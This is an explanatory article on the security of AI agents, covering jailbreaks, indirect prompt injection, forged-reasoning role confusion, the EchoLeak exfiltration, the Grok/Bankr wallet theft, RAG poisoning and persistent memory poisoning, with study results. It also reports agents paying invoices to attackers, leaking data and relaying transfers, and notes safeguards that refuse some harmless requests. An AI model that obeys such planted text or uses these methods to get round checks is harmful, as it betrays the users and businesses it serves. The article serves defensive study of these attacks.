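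A criminal might need more or less time than the institute's testers did. OpenAI has given the testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, access to the reasoning of its monitoring models and the ability to disable some protections during tests. An outsider without this help or the testers' expertise would probably take longer. But an outsider may not have to discover anything if somebody else has already published a working method.

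Results from 2026 show that defences have improved but still fail. In February the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT at the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a universal jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including when the model acted as an agent over many turns.

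The security vendor Penligent, summarizing OpenAI's system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, says the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. FAR.AI later tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 below an estimated cost of $14,000. The two findings are compatible because, before releasing the model, OpenAI blocked the specific attacks the institute had reported. FAR.AI's other two models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were far cheaper to break. Costs across the four differed more than a hundredfold, so a company's choice of model affects how well its agent resists jailbreaks.

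In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a further improvement: GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies then attacked the model with its classifiers in place. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unlock prohibited help and leave the model capable of doing the work. OpenAI's automated search did find new jailbreaks that yielded help with developing cyberattacks, and the company added protections against them.

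Astra may still have a universal jailbreak despite these results. OpenAI calls jailbreaks "endemic" to AI models and aims to make them expensive to find. The protection also blocks some legitimate use. In tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. OpenAI warns that its safeguards may sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

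### When the user is not the owner

When the person who jailbreaks an agent also runs it, the jailbreak violates the developer's policy but doesn't harm them. In the espionage campaign, the group ran its own agents, and the victims were other organisations. Someone who jailbreaks a personal assistant on their own laptop isn't attacking its owner either.

The objection fails when a company offers an agent to the public. Suppose the manufacturer adds a sales assistant to its website, with a system prompt that permits discounts of up to 5% and forbids revealing what other customers pay. If a customer talks the assistant into a 40% discount, the model's developer may not object, since it has no policy on the manufacturer's prices. The manufacturer loses money, and the customer needed only the access that every visitor has.

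The rule in this example comes from the system prompt, not from safety training, and OpenAI classifies attempts to override such instructions as direct prompt injection. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.99% of these attempts. However, OpenAI used the same automated attack system, GPT-Red, in training the model, so attackers who use other methods may succeed more often. If the system prompt lets the assistant make exceptions for loyal customers, a customer may also be able to get a discount without contradicting the prompt, by lying convincingly about past orders. Classifiers designed to detect help with weapons or hacking would not flag an overly generous discount.

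Jailbreaks aimed at the developer's rules can hurt the owner too. If visitors use the sales assistant to seek help with hacking, their requests reach OpenAI through the manufacturer's account, which OpenAI could restrict or ban. Businesses can attach an identifier to each end user's traffic so that OpenAI can act against that person instead of the whole account. Without these identifiers, it is harder for OpenAI to separate one abusive visitor from everyone else on the account.

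## Instructions hidden in content the agent reads

In an indirect prompt injection, the instruction comes from a third party rather than the user, through an email, web page or other text that the agent reads. Unlike a jailbreak, it may involve a task the agent does every day. For example, the purchasing assistant already pays invoices, so an attacker only has to change where the money goes.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave the first full statement of the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompts. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model can search the web or open files, anyone who can place text where the model will read it can prompt it too. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Text on the page could control the model, even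 if the text was hidden from the user.

An attacker can leave the text on a public page and wait for a search to find it, email it to someone whose assistant reads the mail, or trick a user into pasting it. Greshake and colleagues list possible effects familiar from ordinary cybercrime, including data theft, fraud and the spread of malware. They also note that an attacker may not have to script every step, since a model given only a goal could work out some of them itself. A more capable agent may therefore need less guidance from an attacker as well as from its user.

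### One email to the purchasing assistant

Suppose a stranger posing as the packaging supplier emails the manufacturer an invoice for $3,200. The payment terms include an instruction for whatever software processes the invoice to use a different bank account from the one in the contract.

1. An employee asks the assistant to deal with the morning's invoices, without having read the email.
2. The model outputs a call to search the mailbox. The software copies the email and the invoice into the context window, where they follow the system prompt and the employee's request.
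3. The model reads the whole sequence before producing its next output. Its task is to pay the invoice, and the planted sentence looks like a detail of how to do that. The model outputs a payment call with the attacker's account number.
4. The payment system receives a request from the assistant's account, with a valid key and for a sum below the $5,000 limit. It transfers the money.
5. The model tells the employee that it has paid the invoice.

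The attacker had no permission to spend the company's money, but the assistant did. Security engineers call a program like this a confused deputy, meaning one that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The same method works for exfiltration, or sending private data to an attacker. For example, the planted sentence could ask the assistant to email the supplier contracts to an outside address.

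A recent model may ignore one planted instruction and follow another. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes a small test in which Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model each carried out ten tasks with a cryptocurrency wallet. Six of the tasks contained planted text. Both models ignored a fake invoice that gave the attacker's address, but both proposed a deposit to a fake bridge (a service for moving funds between blockchains) that the attacker had inserted into documentation. Haiku also reported trying to follow two other planted instructions, but a safety filter in the surrounding software blocked those attempts.

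Twelve trials are too few to establish a success rate, and the researchers had told the models that the blockchain was a test system, which may have made them more careful. The difference between the invoice and the bridge is still plausible, because invoices with a changed payment address are a well-known fraud, whereas documentation is where an agent would normally look up which service to use.

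Some planted instructions don't tell the agent to do anything that resembles fraud. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies sellers who control only the text about their own product. The text directs the agent to favour the product, relate it to what the agent knows about the user, and offer to help the user adopt it. The seller never sees the user's data and doesn't change the facts about any product.

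The researchers used GPT-5 as the assistant in three software environments, with six models playing the users. In all 18 combinations of environment and user model, the simulated users chose the seller's product more often than they did when the seller's text was neutral. The average increase ranged from 33.7 to 77.4 percentage points across environments. Real buyers may be harder to sway than simulated ones. The product always met the user's core requirements, so the likely harm was a worse or more expensive choice, not a useless one.

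This matters to a manufacturer whose assistant compares suppliers by reading their catalogues. Requiring an employee to approve each purchase might not help much, because the simulated users in this experiment made the final decision and were still swayed.

### Why the model does not keep orders and data apart

A language model reads the instructions and data in its context window as one sequence of ordinary language and uses all of it to predict what comes next. The context window has no separate channel for instructions, whereas a database has a formal language in which programmers can mark some text as data.

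A rule that emails must never affect the assistant's actions would not work either, because the assistant has to take the amount due from the supplier's invoice. An employee may even ask it to follow the delivery instructions in an email. The assistant has to use the supplier's text to do what the employee wants, without letting the supplier give it new goals.

Developers try to teach models this distinction with role labels in the context window. Text from a tool carries a tool label, and the model learns in training to use it as information but not to obey it. Chu surveyed 116 papers and traces every attack in the survey's tool category to "principal trust inversion", in which text from a low-ranking source gets the authority of a higher-ranking one.

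This failure could occur because the model registers the label correctly but follows the instruction anyway, or because it doesn't register who wrote the text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue for the second explanation, attributing role confusion to cues such as style, which can outweigh the label.

### Testing for role confusion

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, then act on its conclusions. Ye and colleagues tested whether a model would mistake someone else's text for its own reasoning. They had a second model write fake reasoning in the target model's style, concluding that a forbidden request was allowed, and added it to the user's message. A model that relied on the label marking the message as the user's would treat the fake reasoning as the user's words.

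The researchers tested the attack on six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard jailbreak test set. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. With the forged reasoning, the rate exceeded 80% for the gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and ranged from 17% to 52% for the GPT-5 models. Forged passages that allowed the request for an absurd reason, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as often as plausible ones.

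The researchers then had a model reword each passage, keeping the argument but removing the phrasing typical of the target's reasoning. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which is hard to explain unless style itself mattered. But these were jailbreaks, in which the user was the attacker, so the result doesn't show that rewording suspicious emails would protect an agent as much.

In a separate test, Ye and colleagues asked agents with access to a file of secrets to summarize a web page that contained a hidden command to upload the file.

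| Where the attacker's text was | What the researchers varied | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Style of the forged reasoning | 61% in the model's own style, 10% after rewording |
| Web page | Whether forged reasoning accompanied the command | 0–2% without it (26% for gpt-oss-20b), 56–70% with it |
| Web page | How the surrounding text presented the command | 2% where the command registered least as user text, 70% where it registered most |

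The measurement in the last row relies on a probe, a simple classifier trained to identify a passage's label from the model's activations. To train it, the researchers placed identical passages of ordinary web text under each of five labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were the same under every label, the probe could learn only how the labels changed the activations.

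They applied the probes to 200 real conversations in four open models of between 20 and 120 billion parameters. When they labeled user-written text as tool text, the probes still scored it 76% to 88% on average as user text, depending on the model, and never above 20% as tool text. Inside these models, a passage's style had more effect than its label on whether it registered as user text or tool text.

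In the final experiment, the researchers placed one command in 212 contexts, some of which simply stated that the user had written it. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed more often when the command registered more strongly as user text.

This is good but not conclusive evidence for role confusion. A statement that the user wrote the command might give the model a reason to obey even if it has registered the label correctly. Ye and colleagues partly answer this objection by comparing only cases where the text around the command included such a statement. Among these too, attacks succeeded more often when scores were higher.

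The probes also require access to a model's activations, so the researchers could not use them on GPT-5 or other closed models. Developers have since trained newer models to resist injection, and Willison thinks this training is effective. Role confusion may therefore be weaker in the leading models of late 2026, but the published probe results do not show whether it is.

Willison also describes a related attack from August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google returned their models' reasoning to customers in encrypted form, and researchers found that they could feed it into other sessions and models. Models were much more likely to follow an instruction that had entered their reasoning this way. The attack used real model reasoning rather than an imitation, but it helps explain why imitating the style of that reasoning is so effective. The researchers could no longer carry out the attack after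 they reported it.

Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injection mainly by recognizing familiar attacks, not by keeping track of who wrote what. A model that relies on recognition may miss an attack worded in a new way, and it may also obstruct its own user. If the purchasing assistant learned to distrust every change of bank account, it would reject a real supplier's new account even after an employee had confirmed it.

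### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's confidential information. Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's Office applications, can read the user's emails and any files the user can open. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's disclosure.

The attacker sent an employee an email with no attachment or malware. The email's instructions looked like ordinary business content, so Microsoft's injection classifier did not flag them. The email had no effect until Copilot retrieved it, along with internal material, to answer a question from the employee. The instructions then led Copilot to include an image in its answer, with sensitive information written into the image's web address. The application automatically tried to load the image, which sent the address, and the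 information in it, to the attacker.

Two other controls should have prevented this. Copilot had a filter that removed external links from its answers, but the filter did not recognize the form this link took. The application also loaded images only from sites on an approved list, but the attack sent the request through a Microsoft service that was on the list. The email told Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, so the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

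Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click a link. The attack still required the employee to use Copilot and Copilot to retrieve the email.

Aim reported the problem privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. When Aim published its findings on 11 June 2025, Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" attack of its kind, which is true in the sense that it worked on a product companies were using, though there are no known victims.

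The injection classifier was the only one of the three controls that dealt with how the model might respond to hostile text. The other two failed the way ordinary web software sometimes does. Fixing either one would have blocked this route for getting data out, but Copilot would have remained just as open to planted instructions. The purchasing assistant is more exposed to data theft because it can send email, so an attacker wouldn't need the image.

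Even an agent that can only read web pages may be able to send data out. Willison recounts how Ayush Paul got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer in July 2026. Anthropic had restricted which addresses Claude could open, but Claude could still follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site where the links Claude followed spelled out the information. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following such links. In August, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported further demonstrations of data theft, against Copilot and xAI's chatbot Grok.

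### The Grok and Bankr theft

Bankr is a service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions in response to plain-language posts on the social network X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok replies to people on X from its own account, so it had a wallet too. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, nobody at xAI administered the wallet.

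On 4 May 2026, Bankr's bot sent three billion of the wallet's DRB tokens to an attacker. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* and BeInCrypto describe what happened:

1. The attacker gave Grok's wallet a Bankr membership token, which unlocked the ability to make large transfers.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok that contained a payment instruction in Morse code.
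3. Grok translated the message and published the result as a reply that tagged Bankr's bot.
4. The bot treated Grok's reply as an order from the wallet's owner and transferred the tokens.

The original post is gone, so its exact content is uncertain. CryptoSlate is less definite about the membership token, saying only that the attacker identified one in the wallet beforehand. BeInCrypto values the transferred tokens at about $174,000 at the time, while CryptoSlate gives $155,000 to $200,000.

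Bankr's developer said 80% of the funds came back. The remaining 20% is in dispute. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some tokens as an informal reward for finding the flaw. BeInCrypto reports that a group representing the token's community called the episode theft, and said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained the attacker's personal details.

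Bankr had recognized the danger before the theft. OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) reports that Bankr's developers cut Grok off in March 2025 after it had used the bot to issue 17 tokens. An earlier version of Bankr's agent also had a fixed rule to ignore Grok's replies, so that one model's output could not direct another. The developers left the rule out when they rewrote the agent, then added a stricter one after the theft.

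Bankr called the theft a prompt injection, which is only partly right. The attacker asked Grok for a translation, as any ordinary user might. The instruction then reached Bankr's bot indirectly, through a reply that really did come from Grok's account. Bankr had decided to treat replies from an account as orders from its owner, so even a model that kept perfect track of who was speaking would have made the same payment.

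The more serious mistakes were in the permissions. Bankr accepted Grok's public replies as authorization, although any X user could influence what Grok wrote. It also let a stranger expand what the wallet could do by sending it a gift. A limit on the amount or the recipient could have stopped the transfer, however the attacker had prompted Grok.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) makes this point by comparing the theft with a reported accident. A stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320, and the agent sent all its tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate. A payment limit could have caught both transfers without anyone having to determine whether there was an attack.

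The manufacturer could face a similar problem if its suppliers also use agents. A supplier's agent would read the purchasing assistant's emails, and its replies would enter the assistant's context window. Someone who manipulated the supplier's agent could then get instructions to the assistant in emails from the supplier's genuine account.

### Website owners who give agents instructions

Some people plant instructions to protect their own content. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), a survey of web pages, found 4,093 instructions meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 meant to expose automated visitors. Site operators had placed 78% of all the instructions found, for any purpose, on their own sites.

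The maintainer of a popular software list on GitHub hid an instruction in the guide for contributors to detect submissions written by bots. In Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026), the maintainer, who reviewed proposed additions by hand, describes how they rose from a handful a day to 20, 50 or more, many with a mechanical feel. According to Feedbagel's *Open Source Maintainer Finds 40% of Pull Requests Are AI-Generated Bots*, the hidden instruction revealed that bots had written about 40% of recent submissions.

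These instructions meet the definition of indirect prompt injection, because a third party wrote them for an agent working for someone else. It is less clear whether they are attacks. Owners have few good alternatives. They can publish a robots.txt file, which lists pages that automated visitors should avoid, but Khodayari and colleagues note that AI agents do not consistently follow it. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) mentions terms of service and watermarks, which also signal the owner's wishes, and describes taking content off the internet as the "draconian" last resort. The maintainer's hidden instruction, by contrast, placed no burden on human contributors.

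But an owner's authority over a page doesn't extend to a visitor's agent. Wang and colleagues make this argument about sellers, and it applies here too. Someone with poor eyesight may use an agent to read a page they have every right to read. If a hidden instruction makes the agent produce random numbers, as many in the survey try to do, the reader gets a useless answer and may never learn why.

Unlike a command, a notice that the owner forbids copying is information, which an agent can report to its user or handle under its operator's policy without taking orders from a web page. But only a few of the protective instructions are just notices. Khodayari and colleagues classified 4,081 of the 4,093 as attempts to override the agent's task.

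Tests that expose bots are harder to judge. Some ask an agent to include a particular word in a form, which does little harm to its user. Others tell the agent to contact an outside server, as a data thief might. The agent can't reliably tell an owner's test from a thief's instructions by the text alone, since a thief can claim to be protecting content. Training a model to ignore thieves' instructions will therefore tend to make it ignore owners' instructions too. Models already disregarded most planted instructions when Khodayari and colleagues tested them, so an owner who needs to keep agents out would do better to require a login.

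## Poisoned documents and poisoned memory

"Poisoned content" can mean stored instructions or false content. A stored instruction is text in a document or saved note that directs the agent to do something. False content only states something untrue, such as the wrong account number for a supplier. A purchasing assistant that ignored every planted instruction could still send money to a thief if it relied on that number.

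### A forged page of bank details

Suppose the manufacturer lets suppliers submit a form with their contact and payment details, and its software files each form in the document store automatically. A stranger submits one under the packaging supplier's name, with the number of an account that the stranger controls. The form contains no request. A week later the real supplier sends a genuine invoice for $3,200, without an account number because the manufacturer already has one. An employee tells the assistant to pay the invoice using the details on file. The assistant searches the store, finds the forged form and transfers the money to the stranger.

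The assistant followed only the employee's instructions, so role confusion did not contribute to the payment. A model that perfectly tracked who wrote what would have made the same payment if it accepted the form as accurate.

The stranger could instead have used the form to store an instruction, such as one to email the supplier contracts to an outside address. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, point out that one such document can affect every user whose query retrieves it. The attacker often needs no special access to add the document, because many companies index product reviews, support tickets or public web pages. Both points also apply to false content.

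False content is harder to detect than a planted instruction. An instruction to email contracts looks out of place in a supplier's form, so a classifier may catch it, but a false account number looks just like a true one. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which proposes a defence for systems that search documents, notes that attackers write such passages to be relevant, fluent and plausible. A filter that examines only the text is therefore judging material the attacker controls. To expose the forged form, somebody would have to check it against a source the stranger could not influence, perhaps by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had.

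### How a passage gets into the top five

Researchers call the combination of a document search and a language model retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The program that searches, the retriever, scores each stored passage by how similar its embedding is to the question's. One common measure is the dot product:

score = q₁t₁ + q₂t₂ + … + qₙtₙ

Here the q's are the numbers in the question's embedding and the t's are those in the passage's. A passage scores highly if its numbers are large in the same positions as the question's, which usually means it is about the same subject. The retriever gives the model the few passages with the highest scores, often five. The score does not measure whether a passage is true or whether its author had any right to say it.

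Suppose seven passages in the manufacturer's store give an account number for the packaging supplier, and three of them are forged. With invented scores, the ranking might look like this:

| Rank | Passage | Score | Account given | Does the model see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forged notice of new bank details | 0.91 | Thief's | Yes |
| 2 | Forged supplier form | 0.89 | Thief's | Yes |
| 3 | Payment clause in the contract | 0.85 | Supplier's | Yes |
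| 4 | Forged payment confirmation | 0.83 | Thief's | Yes |
| 5 | Last year's invoice | 0.80 | Supplier's | Yes |
| 6 | Original supplier form | 0.78 | Supplier's | No |
| 7 | Email about a late payment | 0.71 | Supplier's | No |

Most of the passages in the store are genuine, but three of the five the model receives are forged. The model doesn't literally count votes, but repeated statements that agree tend to influence its answer. Another 20,000 passages on other subjects would offer no protection, because they wouldn't be retrieved for this question.

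### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted passage must meet. For the retrieval condition, the retriever must select the passage when given the attacker's chosen question. For the generation condition, the passage must lead the model to give the attacker's chosen answer. These conditions can conflict. For example, a passage that only repeats the question is very similar to it, which helps it get retrieved, but it contains no answer.

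The researchers tested the attack on three collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one from the web. For each collection they chose 100 questions with definite answers, such as who runs a particular company, and had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to each. They planted five passages per question, and the retriever gave the model its top five results. The simulated attacker could not read the collection or query the model. In the harder version of the test, reported here, the attacker also knew nothing about the retriever.

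| Collection | Genuine passages | Correct answers before the attack | Attacker's answers after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

These results are for Google's PaLM 2. The other seven models, including GPT-4, gave the attacker's answer at least 88% of the time.

For each Natural Questions target, the attacker planted five passages in a collection of 2.7 million. On average, 96% of the passages retrieved for those questions were planted, or nearly all five, so the model usually had little or no genuine text to contradict them. When the researchers had the retriever pass on more than five passages, the extra ones were genuine and the attack succeeded less often. The headline figures therefore apply to an attacker who controls almost all the evidence the model reads on one narrow question.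 That may be realistic for a small supplier about whom the company has filed only a few pages, but it is less so for a subject that many documents cover.

Zou and colleagues also compared their attack with simpler ones, which shows what each condition contributes.

| What the attacker planted | Planted share of top five, Natural Questions | Success | Planted share of top five, HotpotQA | Success |
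|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question, with no answer | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% | 99% | 93% |
| A false statement, with nothing added to help retrieval | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| PoisonedRAG | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

A passage that met only the retrieval condition almost never worked. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG did much better than a planted instruction, but the retriever also returned its passages more often, so the gap may not be due to the false content alone. On HotpotQA, where the retriever returned nearly everything the attacker planted, the difference was only six points, so planted instructions worked almost as well as false content on the models of that time.

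### Fewer documents and better search

Five documents per question is a lot to plant in a company's files, and later attacks used fewer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one document per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also used one document, which presented the false answer as a recent change to older information. It had the highest success rate of the attacks compared in 11 of 12 combinations of model and document collection, though its lead was small on the MS-MARCO collection. An attack could also work when its document did not rank first.

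This weakens the protection of retrieving more passages. If a forged notice says that the supplier changed banks last month, the contract and old invoices don't contradict it, since they would show the old account either way. Suppliers do change banks, so the assistant can't simply trust the account that most passages show.

Many commercial systems add a second step to the search, which helps. The retriever first collects a larger set of candidate documents. A reranker, a model that reads the question and each candidate together, then reorders the candidates and passes on the best. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested two rerankers that they had trained only on ordinary documents. Llama 3 8B answered the questions, which came from the Natural Questions dataset.

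| Attack | Success without a reranker | With the first reranker | With the second reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Plain false statement | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |

The rerankers almost eliminated the planted instructions but left most of the plain false statements in place. This is probably because a reranker favors passages that answer the question well, which a confident false statement can appear to do but a command does not. The test also included a step that removed an advantage many planted passages get from their wording, so the rerankers may not be responsible for the whole reduction.

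The same researchers then designed an attack to work against rerankers, and it was effective even with a single planted document. A reranker gives a company better protection against older attacks, but it may not stop new ones.

These studies mostly used small models. *ToxicRAG* tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on samples of the collections and 100 questions from each. The leading models of late 2026 may be better at detecting when two passages conflict. That would help if the assistant then asked an employee, but even a very capable model can't always determine from the text alone which account number is right.

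### Notes that outlast the email

Somebody has to file a document to change a document store, but an agent's memory can change after every session because the agent's own software selects what to keep. An attacker who can get the agent to read an email may therefore be able to poison its memory without access to any store.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email which claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice. An agent with memory might save the claim as the user's preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the context window. The false claim then works as a stored instruction, because the agent acts on what it believes the user wants.

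Memory also lets an attacker delay an attack. In a post on guarding AI memory, Microsoft (2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that reads a shared document with hidden instructions and does nothing unusual. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions. The assistant then adds the attacker's text to its memory and starts passing on changes to the user's schedule. Microsoft based the scenario on cases that three security researchers reported to it. An investigator who looked only at the later conversation would not find the document that started the attack.

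### How MemoryDojo follows one instruction

*MemoryDojo* is a benchmark that measures what happens to a planted instruction over many sessions. It contains 155 trajectories, each a series of 3 to 60 tasks that an agent carries out in order. The tasks involve office work, travel, banking and the messaging program Slack. In 93 trajectories, all the tasks come from a single area, and in another 31 the areas are mixed. The last 31 repeat the mixed tasks, but the agent starts each trajectory with about 48 earlier conversations in its memory.

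Every task is a separate session with a fresh context window. At the start of each session, the memory system searches its saved material for anything relevant to the user's request, and the software adds the results before the request. The agent then does the task, using tools as needed. Afterwards, the software sends a record of the session, including the tool results, to the memory system, which may extract facts from it, rewrite it, or link it to older entries.

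The attacker adds text to one tool result, normally in the first session, and does nothing more. In the banking tasks, for example, the text tries to make the agent transfer $10 to the attacker's account. The researchers then measure five things:

- Insertion is the share of trajectories in which the memory system saved the instruction, whether word for word, reworded or in part. A language model makes this judgment.
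- Retrieval is the share of later sessions in which the memory system returned some form of the instruction to the agent.
- Persistence means that the returned text came from an entry saved or changed right after the attack.
- Propagation means that it came from an entry that the memory system created or rewrote in a later session.
- Behavioural reach is the share of trajectories in which the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session. A stricter version counts the share of all later tasks.

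The instruction can spread without further effort by the attacker. If the agent retrieves it and makes the $10 transfer, the session record includes the transfer, which the memory system may save as a new entry. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that several such entries could make the instruction look like an established practice.

### Results for five memory systems

The researchers tested five open-source memory systems with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and all five were susceptible. The table covers the 93 trajectories within a single area. The last two columns show the results when the researchers adapted the planted text to each system.

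| Memory system | What it stores | Insertion | Retrieval | Later tasks affected | Trajectories affected | Later tasks, adapted attack | Trajectories, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and relations | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | Layered memory with a core that is always present | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
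| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | Facts linked to records of past sessions | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

Four of the systems saved the instruction almost every time, so the differences between them arose mainly at retrieval. A-MEM searches notes that can keep much of a session's original text. Graphiti also keeps the text, but its search returns only short statements of how things are related. In one banking trajectory, Graphiti stored the instruction exactly but left it out of the search results. Mem0 saved the instruction less often, possibly because the instruction sometimes got lost when the system reduced a session to facts.

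Before adaptation, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in only about a quarter of the sessions in which it retrieved the instruction, and in 14% with Mem0.

Memory nonetheless gave the attack more chances to work. With A-MEM, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 25.3% of the sessions where it first read the text, but the attack affected 45.7% of trajectories later. So in at least a fifth of the trajectories, the agent resisted the instruction at first and followed it in a later session. With Letta, the attack affected relatively few trajectories, but the share of later tasks it affected was almost as high as the share of trajectories. This suggests that when an instruction affected a trajectory at all, it affected most of the later tasks. That fits Letta's design, which supplies core memory in every session.

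Adapted attacks affected more trajectories and more later tasks in all five systems. The increase in affected tasks ranged from about 2 percentage points for Graphiti to 31 for Letta. In three systems, the adapted text was less likely than the original to work in the session where it arrived. With Graphiti, the immediate success rate fell from 23.1% to 4.3%, while later success rose. A company testing its agent one session at a time would have concluded that the adapted attack was weaker.

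A long history of ordinary use offered some protection. In the trajectories that began with about 48 earlier conversations, the instruction affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system, and none in Letta, because it competed with many harmless memories. But the agent followed the instruction at least once in 45.2% of trajectories with Memora and 31.5% with A-MEM. One success may be enough for an attacker who wants a payment, but one who wants copies of every invoice needs the agent to comply repeatedly.

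The researchers also ran the adapted attacks on GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. Graphiti had the fewest affected tasks with every model, though the order of the other memory systems changed. None of the four models was among the strongest available by late 2026, and the researchers left testing defences systematically for later work. The results are better evidence that the choice of memory system matters than of how often a current commercial assistant would fail.

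### "Summarize with AI"

Companies are already trying to plant text in assistants' memories. Microsoft's *Manipulating AI Memory for Profit* (2026) examines links to AI assistants found in email traffic over 60 days. The links contained 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, that tried to get an assistant to remember the company favourably.

Most of the links sat behind buttons with labels such as "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the request for a page summary that the user expects, plus an instruction to remember the company as a trusted or preferred source. Some prompts also included whole passages of marketing copy.

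Unlike an instruction in an email or web page, the request reaches the model as a message from the user, because the user's click submitted it. A model that obeyed only its user would have no reason to refuse, so the training that helps against ordinary injection may be little use here. If an employee of the manufacturer clicks such a button on a packaging firm's blog, the assistant could favour that firm weeks later when someone asks for a list of suppliers.

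Every company Microsoft identified was a real business, and one sold security products. Free tools for making the buttons were offered as a way to improve a website's visibility in AI answers. Microsoft compares the practice to manipulating search rankings and to adware, software that forces advertisements on users.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many worked. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. Its warnings about ruined businesses and misled parents are imagined scenarios. There is better evidence that a memory, once saved, can change an assistant's answers. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), an audit of six models, found that a saved preference for certain news outlets changed which outlets the models cited, while a saved note about houseplants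 made no detectable difference. So a planted preference could well affect answers if an assistant saves it, but nobody has shown how often these buttons cause an assistant to save one.

### Instructions that copy themselves

Håkon Måløy built a worm for Microsoft's Copilot in Word that uses a stored instruction to produce false content. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis and uses it as a source for a financial report. Hidden instructions in the analysis lead Copilot to change the company's own figures in the report. The report then also contains the instructions, so a colleague who uses it as a source can trigger them again, even if the market analysis is no longer there.

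The instructions can be in white text on a white page. According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, Word removes colour and font size before passing a document to the model, so Copilot can read text that a person can't see. The attacker doesn't need access to anyone's Microsoft account and only has to get the first document to a victim. After that, colleagues' genuine reports carry the instructions. An employee who was careful with files from outside the company would have no obvious reason to distrust those reports.

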